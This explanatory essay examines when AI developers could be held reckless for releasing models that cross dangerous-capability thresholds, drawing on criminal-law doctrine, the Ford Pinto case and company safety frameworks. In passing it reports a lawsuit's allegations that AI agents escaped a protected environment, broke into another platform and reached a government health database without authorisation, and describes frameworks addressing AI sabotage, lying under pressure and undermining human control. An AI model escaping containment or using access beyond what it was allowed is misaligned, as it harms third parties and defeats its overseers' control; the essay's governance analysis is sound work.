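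Large employers often face this problem. If 10,000 people work on a tunnel and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, the chance that nobody dies is less than 1 in 20,000. The builder is practically certain that the project will kill someone. The Model Penal Code defines conduct to include, "where relevant, a series of acts", so a literal reading could make the builder a knowing killer, even if the tunnel is valuable and the safety measures are excellent.

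The legal scholar Kenneth Simons argued in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012) that knowing an activity will probably harm someone is usually much less culpable than knowing a particular act will harm a particular person. Doing more of a justified activity does not make it unjustified. If each shift in the tunnel is worth its risk, 1,000 such shifts are worth their combined risk, because the benefits grow along with the expected deaths. The probability of at least one death also grows, but it does not measure whether the benefits outweigh the expected deaths.

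However, the identity of the victim can't be what matters. Someone who poisons one of 100 identical bottles in a shop is a murderer, even though they don't know who will drink it and each customer has only a 1 per cent chance of dying. The table compares this case with two others in which each of 100 people has the same 1 per cent chance of death.

| How the risks are related | Chance that at least one person dies | Expected deaths |
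|---|---|---|
| One of 100 bottles contains poison, and each person drinks one | 100% | 1 |
| Each person faces a separate, independent danger | 63% | 1 |
| A single hidden fault, with a 1% chance of existing, would kill everyone | 1% | 1 |

The danger to each person and the expected number of deaths are the same in every row. If culpability depended only on knowing that someone would die, the person responsible for the hidden fault would be treated most leniently, although only that fault could kill all 100 people at once. Under the societal limits on large accidents, such as the Dutch rule, that fault is the worst of the three.

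Recklessness deals with aggregated risks better than knowledge does, because a court can ask whether the whole course of conduct was justified. A company then gains nothing by dividing one dangerous programme into hundreds of decisions and calling each risk insubstantial, and a well-run tunnel project doesn't become a crime because of its size. Deciding which risks belong together is difficult. A manager who approves a year of work has made one decision about all of it, but a driver who takes a small risk every morning may never have considered the total.

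### Does knowledge depend on the stakes?

Philosophers traditionally held that whether someone knows something depends on whether it is true, whether they believe it and how good their grounds are, but not on what they stand to lose if they are wrong. Jason Stanley challenged this in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005) with a version of an example by Keith DeRose. Hannah plans to pay in a cheque on a Friday but finds a long queue at the bank. She remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks earlier. If little depends on the cheque, it seems natural to say she knows the bank will be open tomorrow. If she must pay it in by Saturday to cover an important bill, it seems that she doesn't know and ought to check, even though her memory is just as good.

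Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath argued for a similar view in *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification* (2002). They held that if you know something, it is rational to act as if it were true. Suppose a cook is 99 per cent sure that a sauce contains no nuts, and the trouble of checking the label counts as a loss of 1 unit. If a mistake would cause discomfort that counts as a loss of 10 units, the expected loss from not checking is 0.1, so it is rational to serve the sauce without checking. If a guest has a deadly allergy and the loss would be 100,000 units, the expected loss is 1,000, so the cook should check. On Fantl and McGrath's view, the cook may know that the sauce is safe in the first case but can't know it in the second. This goes further than Rudner, who argued only that the stakes affect how much evidence a scientist needs before accepting a hypothesis.

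The main objection is that knowledge then depends on things that have no bearing on the truth. If the allergic guest cancelled, the cook would come to know that the sauce is safe without learning anything new about it. Defenders accept this because they think it would be odder to say that the cook knows the sauce is safe but must not rely on that knowledge. Ordinary usage gives them little support. In *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge* (2019), David Rose and colleagues put a version of the bank story to people in more than a dozen countries and found little sign that higher stakes made them less willing to say that someone knew.

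Jessica Brown offered a simpler explanation, using the example of a surgeon who checks a patient's notes before removing a kidney. An observer could sensibly say that the surgeon knows which kidney to remove but should check anyway, because a mistake would be terrible. If Brown is right, knowing that something is safe does not always entitle a person to act on that knowledge. The disagreement matters less for recklessness, which requires awareness of a risk rather than knowledge of harm. A cook who remembers the guest's allergy, realises that the sauce might contain nuts and serves it without reading the label has taken an unjustifiable risk on either view.

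## What a test result makes a developer know

Courts usually have to infer what a defendant was aware of. This is easier when an AI developer tests its models and leaves a dated record of what it found and what it did next. But developers with equally alarming results can deserve very different amounts of blame, and a developer with no results may deserve more blame than some developers with alarming ones.

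### Four developers

Four hypothetical companies, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood, share the figures from the worked example: 5 per cent of new models are dangerous, a dangerous model has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe once people can use it, and the tolerated risk is 0.2 per cent. The trigger is a score of 60 on the test marked out of 100.

Alder's testers establish that its model can coach a novice through making a pathogen. Alder now knows of the hazard. Without safeguards, the risk of a catastrophe would be 10 per cent, and safeguards would have to prevent 98 per cent of catastrophes to lower it to 0.2 per cent. Alder adds safeguards, pays outsiders to attack them, concludes on good evidence that they are strong enough, and releases the model. If a catastrophe follows anyway, Alder knowingly took a risk, but probably not an unjustified one. Of the four companies, Alder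 knows the most about its model's dangers and may be the least to blame.

Birch's model scores 66, which leaves an 8 per cent chance that it is dangerous. Birch releases it without new safeguards because nobody has shown that it is dangerous. Birch doesn't know that the model is dangerous, even under the Model Penal Code's looser rule for existing facts, because 8 per cent is not a high probability. But Birch is aware of a 0.8 per cent chance of catastrophe, four times the limit, and recklessness requires only awareness of a risk. If the model had scored 55, the risk would have been 0.16 per cent, and Birch could have released it within the limit without being able to rule out the danger.

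Cedar declines to test, so its model carries the same 0.5 per cent risk as any untested model. If Cedar's managers know how often new models are dangerous, they are aware of that risk and may be reckless even without seeing a test score. Wilful blindness is harder to establish, because they would have to think it highly probable that their model is dangerous, and they put the chance at 5 per cent. If they never thought about the danger, they were at most negligent.

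Cedar's choice is also bad for society. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, releasing an untested model has an expected cost of $5 billion. If Cedar instead used the simple pass-or-fail test from the worked example and delayed every model that failed until it was safe, at $2 billion each, the expected cost would be about $1 billion. Roughly half would come from delays and half from dangerous models that passed. Under Learned Hand's comparison, Cedar is negligent unless the test costs more than the $4 billion it saves.

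Dogwood's model also scores 66. The company then raises its trigger from 60 to 70 and releases the model. Dogwood takes the same risk as Birch but will find it harder to deny that it knew of the risk, because it had written down that a score of 60 called for action. If the score is the only new information, raising the trigger does not make the model any safer. There can be good reasons to raise it, however. The testers might discover that the test rewards a harmless skill, so that models scoring in the 60s are safer than anyone thought. Dogwood should then be able to show that the discovery would have justified the change whatever its own model had scored.

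### The case for calling it reckless

The argument that a developer is reckless if it releases a model that exceeds a dangerous-capability threshold the developer set has four premises: the developer knew of the hazard, the risk was substantial, the safeguards did not reduce it enough, and the benefits did not justify the remaining risk.

Crossing a capability threshold may not show that a model is dangerous. If the developer set the threshold low as a safety buffer, or acts whenever it can't rule out a dangerous ability, it has learned only that the model might be dangerous. The argument still holds if its first premise is weakened, because a person can consciously disregard a risk without knowing that the hazard is real.

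It is harder to show that the risk was substantial, because most thresholds describe a model's abilities, while recklessness concerns the chance of harm. But companies adopt capability thresholds on the presumption that a model beyond them poses an unacceptable risk without protective measures. A developer could admit that its model had crossed a threshold and still say it thought a catastrophe very unlikely, since few people want to cause one and most of them would fail. It can rebut the presumption with a risk estimate it made before the release. If it never made one, its own framework is better evidence than its later assurances.

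The company may reply that it had safeguards, though not the ones it had promised. It might have promised to secure the weights against state-backed thieves but instead offered the model only to a few vetted laboratories. If the company honestly but mistakenly believed this was enough, that suggests negligence rather than recklessness, because it was not aware of the larger risk. That defence is much weaker if the company's own red team had broken the safeguards the week before.

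The premise about benefits is the hardest to establish. A model that can help someone design a pathogen can probably also help someone design a vaccine. But unlike the surgeon in the Model Penal Code's commentary, whose patient had no safer chance, the developer can usually reduce the risk by waiting for better safeguards, so only the benefits that would be lost by waiting count. The expected loss from releasing Birch's model is about $8 billion, so a three-month delay would have to cost society more than that to justify release. Sales that Birch loses to a competitor with a similar product are not a loss of that size to society, because the customers still get most of the benefit.

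Even if all four premises hold, the release must also be a gross deviation from acceptable behaviour, and a company might argue that its competitors do the same. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American case in which a tugboat owner made a similar argument. Most tugs carried no working radio receiver, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo it could save. That case concerned negligence. Common practice might help the company more in a prosecution for recklessness, since jurors may hesitate to call conduct a gross deviation when a whole industry behaves that way.

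A test result that crosses a dangerous-capability threshold is good evidence that the developer was aware of the risk and some evidence that the risk was substantial. A prosecutor would need other evidence about the safeguards and the benefits. They would not necessarily have to prove that a catastrophe occurred, because the Model Penal Code also makes it an offence to recklessly put another person in danger of death.

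### What a company knows

In a large company, the person who sees the test score may not be the person who approves the release, and neither may know enough to recognise the risk. In the earlier example, a developer assumed that ten groups a year might attempt a biological attack, so a model could double each group's chances of success before it reached the limit. Suppose the testers measure an uplift of 1.3 times and report that the model is well within the limit, while a threat analyst in another department learns that there are now 100 such groups. Releasing the model would add 3 in 10,000 to the annual chance of a successful attack, three times the limit, but no employee knows both the uplift and the new number of groups.

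*Operationalising Extended Cognition* (Perrier, 2025) calls the two main ways courts decide what a company knows the identification and collective-knowledge doctrines. Under the identification doctrine, the company knows what its "directing mind and will" knows. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1972), the House of Lords decided that the manager of a single supermarket was too junior to count. The tester and the analyst would be too junior as well. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains that American law can hold companies liable for what even junior employees do within the scope of their jobs, but that is little help if no employee has done anything wrong.

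Under the collective-knowledge doctrine, courts treat a company as knowing everything its employees know between them. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, and the bank failed to file the reports the law required. The trial judge instructed the jury to apply the doctrine, and the appeal court approved because companies divide information among their staff and should not escape liability by doing so. On this approach, the developer knows all the facts that put its model over the limit.

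A company can have the facts without being aware of what they add up to. Nobody at the developer had combined the number of groups with the uplift, so nobody consciously disregarded the resulting risk. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to let the government piece together what separate employees knew to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims. Negligence would be a more convincing accusation, since a company that assesses catastrophic risks should make sure its testers and threat analysts talk to each other.

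Perrier proposes measuring corporate knowledge by how easily and reliably a company can establish a fact. In the formula, t is the expected time needed to find the answer, τ is a reference time chosen for the context, and e is the chance that the procedure gives a wrong answer:

score = (1 − e) / (1 + t/τ)

The company counts as knowing a fact if its best available procedure for finding it scores above a threshold. Suppose the reference time is ten days and the threshold is 0.7. A search that takes two days and is wrong 10 per cent of the time scores 0.75, so the company knows the fact. If the company's records are so scattered that the same search takes 40 days, the search scores 0.18 and the company does not know the fact.

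Perrier argues that a board has a weak excuse for not knowing a fact that a quick search would have found, and that deciding not to run an easy query could be evidence of wilful blindness. This seems right as a way to judge ignorance, but calling such a fact "knowledge" confuses what a company knew with what it should have found out. It would also hold companies with well-organised records responsible for more than companies with chaotic ones.

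Another problem is that Perrier lets the threshold depend on the stakes. If higher stakes required a higher threshold, as Jason Stanley's view of knowledge might suggest, it would be harder to show that a company knew of a catastrophic danger than of a trivial one. For liability, the threshold should fall as the stakes rise.

### The incentive not to look

If a bad test result can prove awareness, a cautious lawyer might advise a company not to run the test. Suppose the developer bears the $2 billion cost of each delay. The pass-or-fail test flags about 23.5 per cent of models, so a developer that tests every model and acts on each flag can expect to spend $470 million per model on delays, while Cedar spends nothing. If courts punished companies only for dangers they knew about, the careful company would be at a disadvantage.

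Internal records can become evidence long before any catastrophe. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the US Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry into possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards. The Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and in a deception case a test result could matter because it contradicts what a company told its customers, even if the risk was too small for anyone to call the company reckless.

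Kierans and colleagues think the fear of creating evidence is exaggerated. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough records of good governance can greatly reduce a company's exposure to liability. They also cite a study of Japanese nuclear regulation before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge despite formal compliance. Records help a company such as Alder, which can show that it found a danger and dealt with it. They help Birch much less, so a company that expects to release its models whatever it finds still has a reason not to look for dangers.

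A duty to test addresses the worry more directly. Penalising developers who fail to test, whether or not anyone is harmed, can remove the incentive to stay ignorant. To do so in this example, the penalty would have to exceed $470 million per model if the regulator caught every omission, and $940 million if it caught half of them. Laws in the European Union and California already require some developers to assess catastrophic risks.

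Such a duty would leave developers an incentive to test badly. A company could satisfy it with a short question set and little elicitation, then file a reassuring result. Outside testers would make this harder, as would a rule that treats an inadequately tested model as having failed.

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) proposes strict liability offences for AI developers in cases of public harm and systemic risk. Under strict liability, a prosecutor does not have to prove what the company knew, so a developer would gain nothing from ignorance and could avoid some penalties by finding dangers early. But a fine after the event deters less if the harm is too large for the company to pay for, so strict liability works better alongside a duty to test than in place of one.

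### The Ford Pinto

In 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and another car hit it from behind. The Pinto caught fire, killing the driver, Lily Gray, and severely burning her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. In 1978 a jury awarded Grimshaw $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million.

In 1973, two Ford employees prepared a cost-benefit analysis for federal regulators, who were considering a rule on fuel leaks in cars that roll over. It covered 12.5 million cars and light trucks from all manufacturers. It put the cost of compliance at $137 million and the benefit to society at $49.5 million, from preventing 180 deaths, 180 serious burn injuries and 2,100 vehicle fires. The value of $200,000 per death came from the regulators. In the popular account, this analysis is a memo in which Ford worked out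 that compensating burned customers would cost less than spending $11 per car to make the Pinto safe. But the analysis did not estimate what Ford would pay in lawsuits, and it did not deal with rear-end collisions or with the Pinto in particular. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz corrected these errors in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991).

In 1981 a California appeal court upheld the reduced award in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, citing crash tests from which Ford had learned that the Pinto's fuel tank was vulnerable at modest speeds. Engineers could have made the tank much safer for a few dollars per car. The court also cited a 1971 document that recommended saving $20.9 million by delaying fuel tank protection on all Ford cars from 1974 to 1976. It found substantial evidence that Ford had consciously disregarded the probability of injury. The tests made Ford aware of the danger, and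 its decision to proceed without an inexpensive fix made that awareness damning. But awareness did not guarantee a criminal conviction. In 1980 an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide after three teenagers died in another Pinto.

Jurors may hold a risk analysis against the company that made it. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi presented almost 500 mock jurors with cases in which a car company had decided against a safety improvement. The jurors tended to punish companies that had weighed the cost of the improvement against the lives it would save. A company that placed a higher value on each life could face larger damages, although a higher value leads to safer cars. An AI developer might conclude that it should never write down the probability of disaster it would tolerate.

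Leaving out a numerical limit would be a mistake, because a developer that releases a model without one still accepts some risk. A written limit is prudent if the developer sets it before seeing the test result, counts harm to outsiders and delays any model that exceeds it. Nuclear and aviation regulators publish such limits, and few people take them as proof that the regulators are willing to see people die. A written limit looks much worse if it compares the cost of a safeguard with the developer's own legal bills, or if the developer releases a model that exceeds it.

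Under Italian or German law, a written comparison could help a prosecutor show that managers had pictured a particular harm and accepted it for the sake of a goal. But a limit of 1 in 10,000 that the company enforces is also evidence that it was trying to avoid the harm. Courts should therefore ask what the company did with the number, because treating the number itself as proof that managers accepted the harm would favour companies like Cedar.

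### General warnings and particular models

Leaders and researchers at AI companies have often said that AI could kill everyone. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed in a public post that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to the British radio station Gaydio, Hubinger also called the risk from present models "low" in the same post.

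The two estimates are consistent if most of the danger comes from future models. For example, a risk of 0.01 per cent a year for three years and 1.5 per cent a year for the next seven comes to just over 10 per cent over the decade. Spread evenly, that is about 1 per cent a year, a hundred times the assumed risk from the models of the first three years. Nobody can therefore work out from a ten-year estimate how dangerous today's model is. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate for an unprecedented event, not a measurement.

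The estimate matters more to the decision whether to continue the whole programme. Hubinger worried that AI would build smarter versions of itself, and today's models could contribute to that even if they are safe to use. A developer that believes each generation brings a dangerous successor closer cannot judge the programme only by whether the latest model is safe. Under the Model Penal Code, conduct can include a series of acts, so a court could consider the programme as a whole. The court would still have to decide whose belief counts as the company's. Hubinger is not Anthropic's chief executive, but Nolan reports that Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks described more senior employees as more concerned about extinction.

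Four non-profits, including Public Citizen, relied on warnings of this kind when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division on 12 November 2026. They asked a San Francisco court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies "know there is no reliable method to control their AI systems". Among other statements, it quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future would go "really, really badly" at roughly 25 per cent.

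Amodei's position makes that statement easier to attribute to Anthropic than Hubinger's, but the statement is vaguer, with no date, no particular model and no definition of "badly". The complaint also quotes remarks that Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, made in 2015, before the company was founded. They can show that Altman had long thought about the danger, but not what OpenAI later learned about any of its models. The plaintiffs also cite Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The warning is good evidence that the company had considered how large the harm could be, but weaker evidence of how likely it thought the harm was, because companies that sell shares have legal reasons to disclose even remote dangers.

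The incidents in the complaint are more specific. The plaintiffs allege that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents escaped from a protected environment at OpenAI and broke into another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to discover it. They also allege that an agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. Such incidents would put a developer on notice that its safeguards had failed in a particular way. If the developer then released a similar model without fixing the fault, the incidents would be much better evidence of recklessness than a chief executive's forecast about AI.

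The plaintiffs may not need to prove recklessness. They rely on California's unfair competition law, under which courts can generally order a business to stop an unlawful practice without proof of intent. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, and knowledge can matter to that claim. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court held paint makers liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous. The paint makers knew what a particular product could do in a particular setting, whereas warnings about superintelligence concern systems that do not exist yet. Those warnings therefore support the plaintiffs' request to halt future development better than they would support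 a claim over any model already on sale.

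## How company frameworks and laws word the line

A company's safety framework can be better evidence of what it knew about a model than its chief executive's forecasts, because in the framework the company describes particular abilities and says what it will do when a model has them. How much the framework proves depends on its wording. Outsiders will struggle to show that a company broke a promise to keep risk "acceptable", but anyone who sees a test score can tell whether the company kept its promise to hold that score below 5 per cent.

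The wording changes often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, its fifth version of the year. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April, and the company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, still assesses the model against the framework's levels. OpenAI announced a rewrite of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in August 2026, but that month it was still applying the definitions from April 2025.

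### What counts as crossing the line

All three companies have a threshold for models that help people with modest skills or resources to make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic's applies when a model can "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain such weapons and use them. OpenAI calls its threshold High and defines it as "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, compared with the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind calls its threshold a critical capability level and defines it as uplift that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". It is unclear from these definitions whether an uplift of 1.5 times would meet the thresholds.

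Google DeepMind's version is the closest to a risk threshold, since expected harm is probability multiplied by size. But "severe" could describe either the attack itself or the expected harm the model adds. If a model adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people, it has crossed the line on the first reading but may not have on the second, because the added expected harm is ten deaths. In April the company added a lower, "tracked" level for harm that is significant but not severe. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI's staff, points out that the company does not explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins.

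Anthropic is more specific about new kinds of weapon. Its second threshold covers models that can replace one of the few hundred leading specialists a weapons programme would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic assumes a programme with millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates from top universities, and a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The baseline is a world with only the AI models of 2023. OpenAI's equivalent, the Critical level, covers models that enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. Testers can't run a decisive experiment for either threshold without making the weapon, so someone has to judge from partial tasks.

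The companies also disagree about which dangers need a threshold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have one for cyberattacks, but none of Anthropic's four thresholds covers them. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI decides how many systems count as "many".

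Anthropic's third threshold concerns sabotage by the AI itself. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets, once it is "plausible" that they could irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. Google DeepMind's tracked level for stealth applies when the company "cannot rule out" that a model without further safeguards would significantly undermine human control. Under both wordings, a possibility is enough to cross the line, so the burden of proof is on the developer. The GovAI commentary calls Google DeepMind's definition vague and notes that nobody can tell which tests the company would use to apply it.

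Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, sets an outcome-based threshold. Meta committed to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario, meaning that they could not carry it out with other tools. If a model gave significant help but not enough to carry out the scenario, Meta would not release it until safeguards had reduced the risk to a moderate level.

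### Doubling the rate of progress

The thresholds for automating AI research are the most numerical. Anthropic's fourth threshold covers research in several fields, including energy and weapons, but the company currently tests only for AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. A dramatic acceleration in AI progress, which Anthropic defines as "double the rate of progress", also crosses the threshold.

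Anthropic explains the phrase with an example in which developers normally use three times as much computation each year and use it three times as efficiently, so the effective scale of their models grows 9-fold. Two such years multiply it by 81, so the rate of progress has doubled if effective scale grows 81-fold in one year. If computation still grew only threefold that year, efficiency would have to improve 27-fold, which normally takes three years. Doubling the rate of progress could therefore require researchers to improve efficiency at three times their usual pace.

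The pace must also be double both what Anthropic would have expected and the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. It must be plausible that automation is a substantial cause, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. In July, Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not crossed if progress stays constant only because AI is making up for a slowdown elsewhere. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its usual pace without AI, keeping it at the usual pace doubles the rate compared with a world without AI but does not cross the threshold. Anthropic wants to detect the start of a runaway process, and in this case it sees a strong argument that the trend would simply continue.

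OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is higher. It requires either a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or progress fast enough, for several months, to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. Tripling the pace of progress could cross Anthropic's line but would fall well short of OpenAI's speed test. Google DeepMind has one level for AI progress that accelerates "substantially" from historical rates and another for models that can fully automate the work of "any team" of its researchers on AI capabilities, which could mean every team or at least one.

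### Early warnings

Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company analyses how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response. If the company judges the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant, the response may include changing the alert threshold. Under those conditions, it could do what Dogwood did in the earlier example, when Dogwood raised its trigger after seeing its model's score.

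OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance for its automated tests. A model that exceeds one has not necessarily reached High or Critical, because the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, makes a "holistic judgment" and can ask for more research. Neither company publishes the scores in its framework. In 2024, Anthropic stopped requiring tests specified in advance and asked its staff to make a case that each model was far enough from the thresholds. Its current policy sets no result in advance as a trigger, except for the measure of AI progress.

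### What happens after the line

OpenAI makes the firmest promise. It won't deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it requires strong security during development. At Critical, it promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it controls how long the halt lasts. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in its model Astra and was pausing the internal work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

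Google DeepMind attaches its conditions mainly to deployment. If a model reaches a critical level for misuse, the company must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model to outsiders, but not before using it internally or developing it further. For models that automate AI research, the condition also covers high-risk internal use. The company recommends a level of security for each threshold but does not require it. It may "otherwise assess" lesser security as adequate, or decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

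Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For the first weapons threshold, the two are close. Anthropic promises to keep safeguards at least as strong as its existing ones, including filters that block dangerous conversations, and expects to meet its own recommendation continuously. For new kinds of weapons, it recommends security that can resist most hacking operations by capable states, but its own plan is to extend its existing protections to more uses and advise policymakers on detecting the threat.

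The gap is similar for automated research. Anthropic recommends that developers prevent even malicious insiders, up to the chief executive, from using the models to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan includes logging all critical development work, using AI to search the logs for signs of sabotage, and pursuing ambitious security research. It has dropped its earlier commitment to pause regardless of what its competitors did, but says it may still choose to pause.

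### How safe is safe enough, and who decides

Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe without safeguards, and the safeguards prevent nine catastrophes out of ten. That leaves a 1 per cent chance, five times the limit used in the worked example. Under Anthropic's recommendation, a developer would need a "strong argument" that people will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. A 1 per cent chance would be a large increase over almost any starting point, so the developer should fail this test. OpenAI could say the risk had fallen a great deal, and its managers would decide whether it had fallen "sufficiently". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, objects that the company generally gives no level of assurance for its safeguards, which leaves little commitment.

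Google DeepMind's "acceptable level" leaves the most room for judgement. The company considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will deploy the model, how often people have caused similar harm before and what other public models can do. It says safeguards should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation", and concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Under this wording, a 1 per cent risk might be acceptable if the benefits seemed large enough.

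Anthropic's standard has the opposite weakness when the starting risk is tiny. A model that raised the yearly chance of an attack from 1 in a million to 2 in a million would make an attack twice as likely but add very little risk. The company deals with this partly through the Risk Reports it must publish every three to six months. There it must analyse the risk left after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. A report would be useful evidence in a dispute about recklessness, because it would record what the company was aware of and why it went ahead.

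At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the company's public mission. The board and the Trust must also approve the report if the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that rivals' models already pose. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees them. Google DeepMind refers only to "the appropriate governance function". The GovAI commentary criticises Google DeepMind for not saying who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree.

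Naming the decision-maker also matters for liability. Anthropic's chief executive has to approve the Risk Report, so where courts ask what a company's "directing mind and will" knew, Anthropic would find it difficult to argue that a finding in the report was unknown at that level. A company that leaves the decision to an unnamed function would find that easier to argue.

The table summarises the current texts, except for Meta's, which is from February 2025. It includes xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok.

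| Company | What crosses the line | Response | Standard | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One of four described abilities or uses | Planned safeguards and a published assessment of risk | "Strong argument" for safety, as a recommendation to the industry | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | High or Critical ability | Safeguards before release; at Critical, a halt to development | Risk "sufficiently" minimised | Company leaders, advised by a committee |
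| Google DeepMind | A critical or tracked capability level | Safeguards before release and some internal use | "Acceptable level" of remaining risk | "Appropriate governance function" |
| Meta | Ability to "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | A halt to development; for lesser help, no release | Risk reduced to a moderate level | Meta itself |
| xAI | Risk beyond unpublished acceptance criteria | No further development, release or use until the risk is acceptable | "Acceptable" risk with a "margin of security" | xAI itself |

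### xAI's two numbers

Until recently, xAI came closer than the others to fixing a probability. The framework that xAI (2025) published at the end of December required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to lie less than half the time on MASK, a public test of honesty, before it could be deployed. These requirements limited test results rather than the probability of harm. The tests also measured how a model behaved with its safeguards in place, whereas capability thresholds describe what it could do without them.

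The first number limits the share of questions in one set that the model will answer, but not how dangerous those answers are or what a user can obtain over many attempts. If the set had 100 restricted questions, a model that answered the four worst and refused the other 96 would pass.

xAI's criterion also stayed at an answer rate of 1 in 20 for every model, however capable. If a new model's answers were ten times as likely to lead to a successful attack as the old model's, xAI would have to cut the rate to 1 in 200 to keep the risk the same. The company had no such limit for cyberattacks. It relied on training its models to refuse those requests, because outside tests had found the models less able than a human professional.

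A model that rarely complies with harmful requests on one test may comply more often on another. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model complied with almost no harmful requests in chat, and with at most 2 per cent when users tried tricks to get round its safeguards. On AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks with tools, the rate was 30 per cent. This did not breach the limit of 1 in 20, which applied only to xAI's own set of restricted questions.

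MASK compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. The second number limits how often the model lies under pressure, but a limit of one half is very loose, and frequency is a poor guide to the danger. A model that lied once in 1,000 answers, always to hide sabotage, would pass easily. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique of an earlier version of the framework with the same limits, argues that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". The criterion made no exception for coding models, but the critique describes how xAI dismissed concerns about one coding model's MASK results because few people would use it as a general assistant.

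Even weak numerical limits let people check whether a company has missed them. Anyone with access to Grok could run MASK and compare the result with the limit. That comparison is no longer possible, because xAI (2026) dropped both numbers from the version that took effect on 30 June. The company now applies unspecified acceptance criteria with a "margin of security" and makes an "overall judgment" based on all the evidence.

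In other respects the new text is more thorough. xAI adds manipulation to the dangers it assesses and commits to estimating the probability and severity of each harm. It also acknowledges that the most capable models can already give "meaningful uplift" to cyberattackers. xAI would therefore find it hard to deny that it knew of the hazard, but outsiders have less information about how much of the resulting risk it will accept.

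### California's 50 deaths

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft. xAI quoted the numerical thresholds in its December framework.

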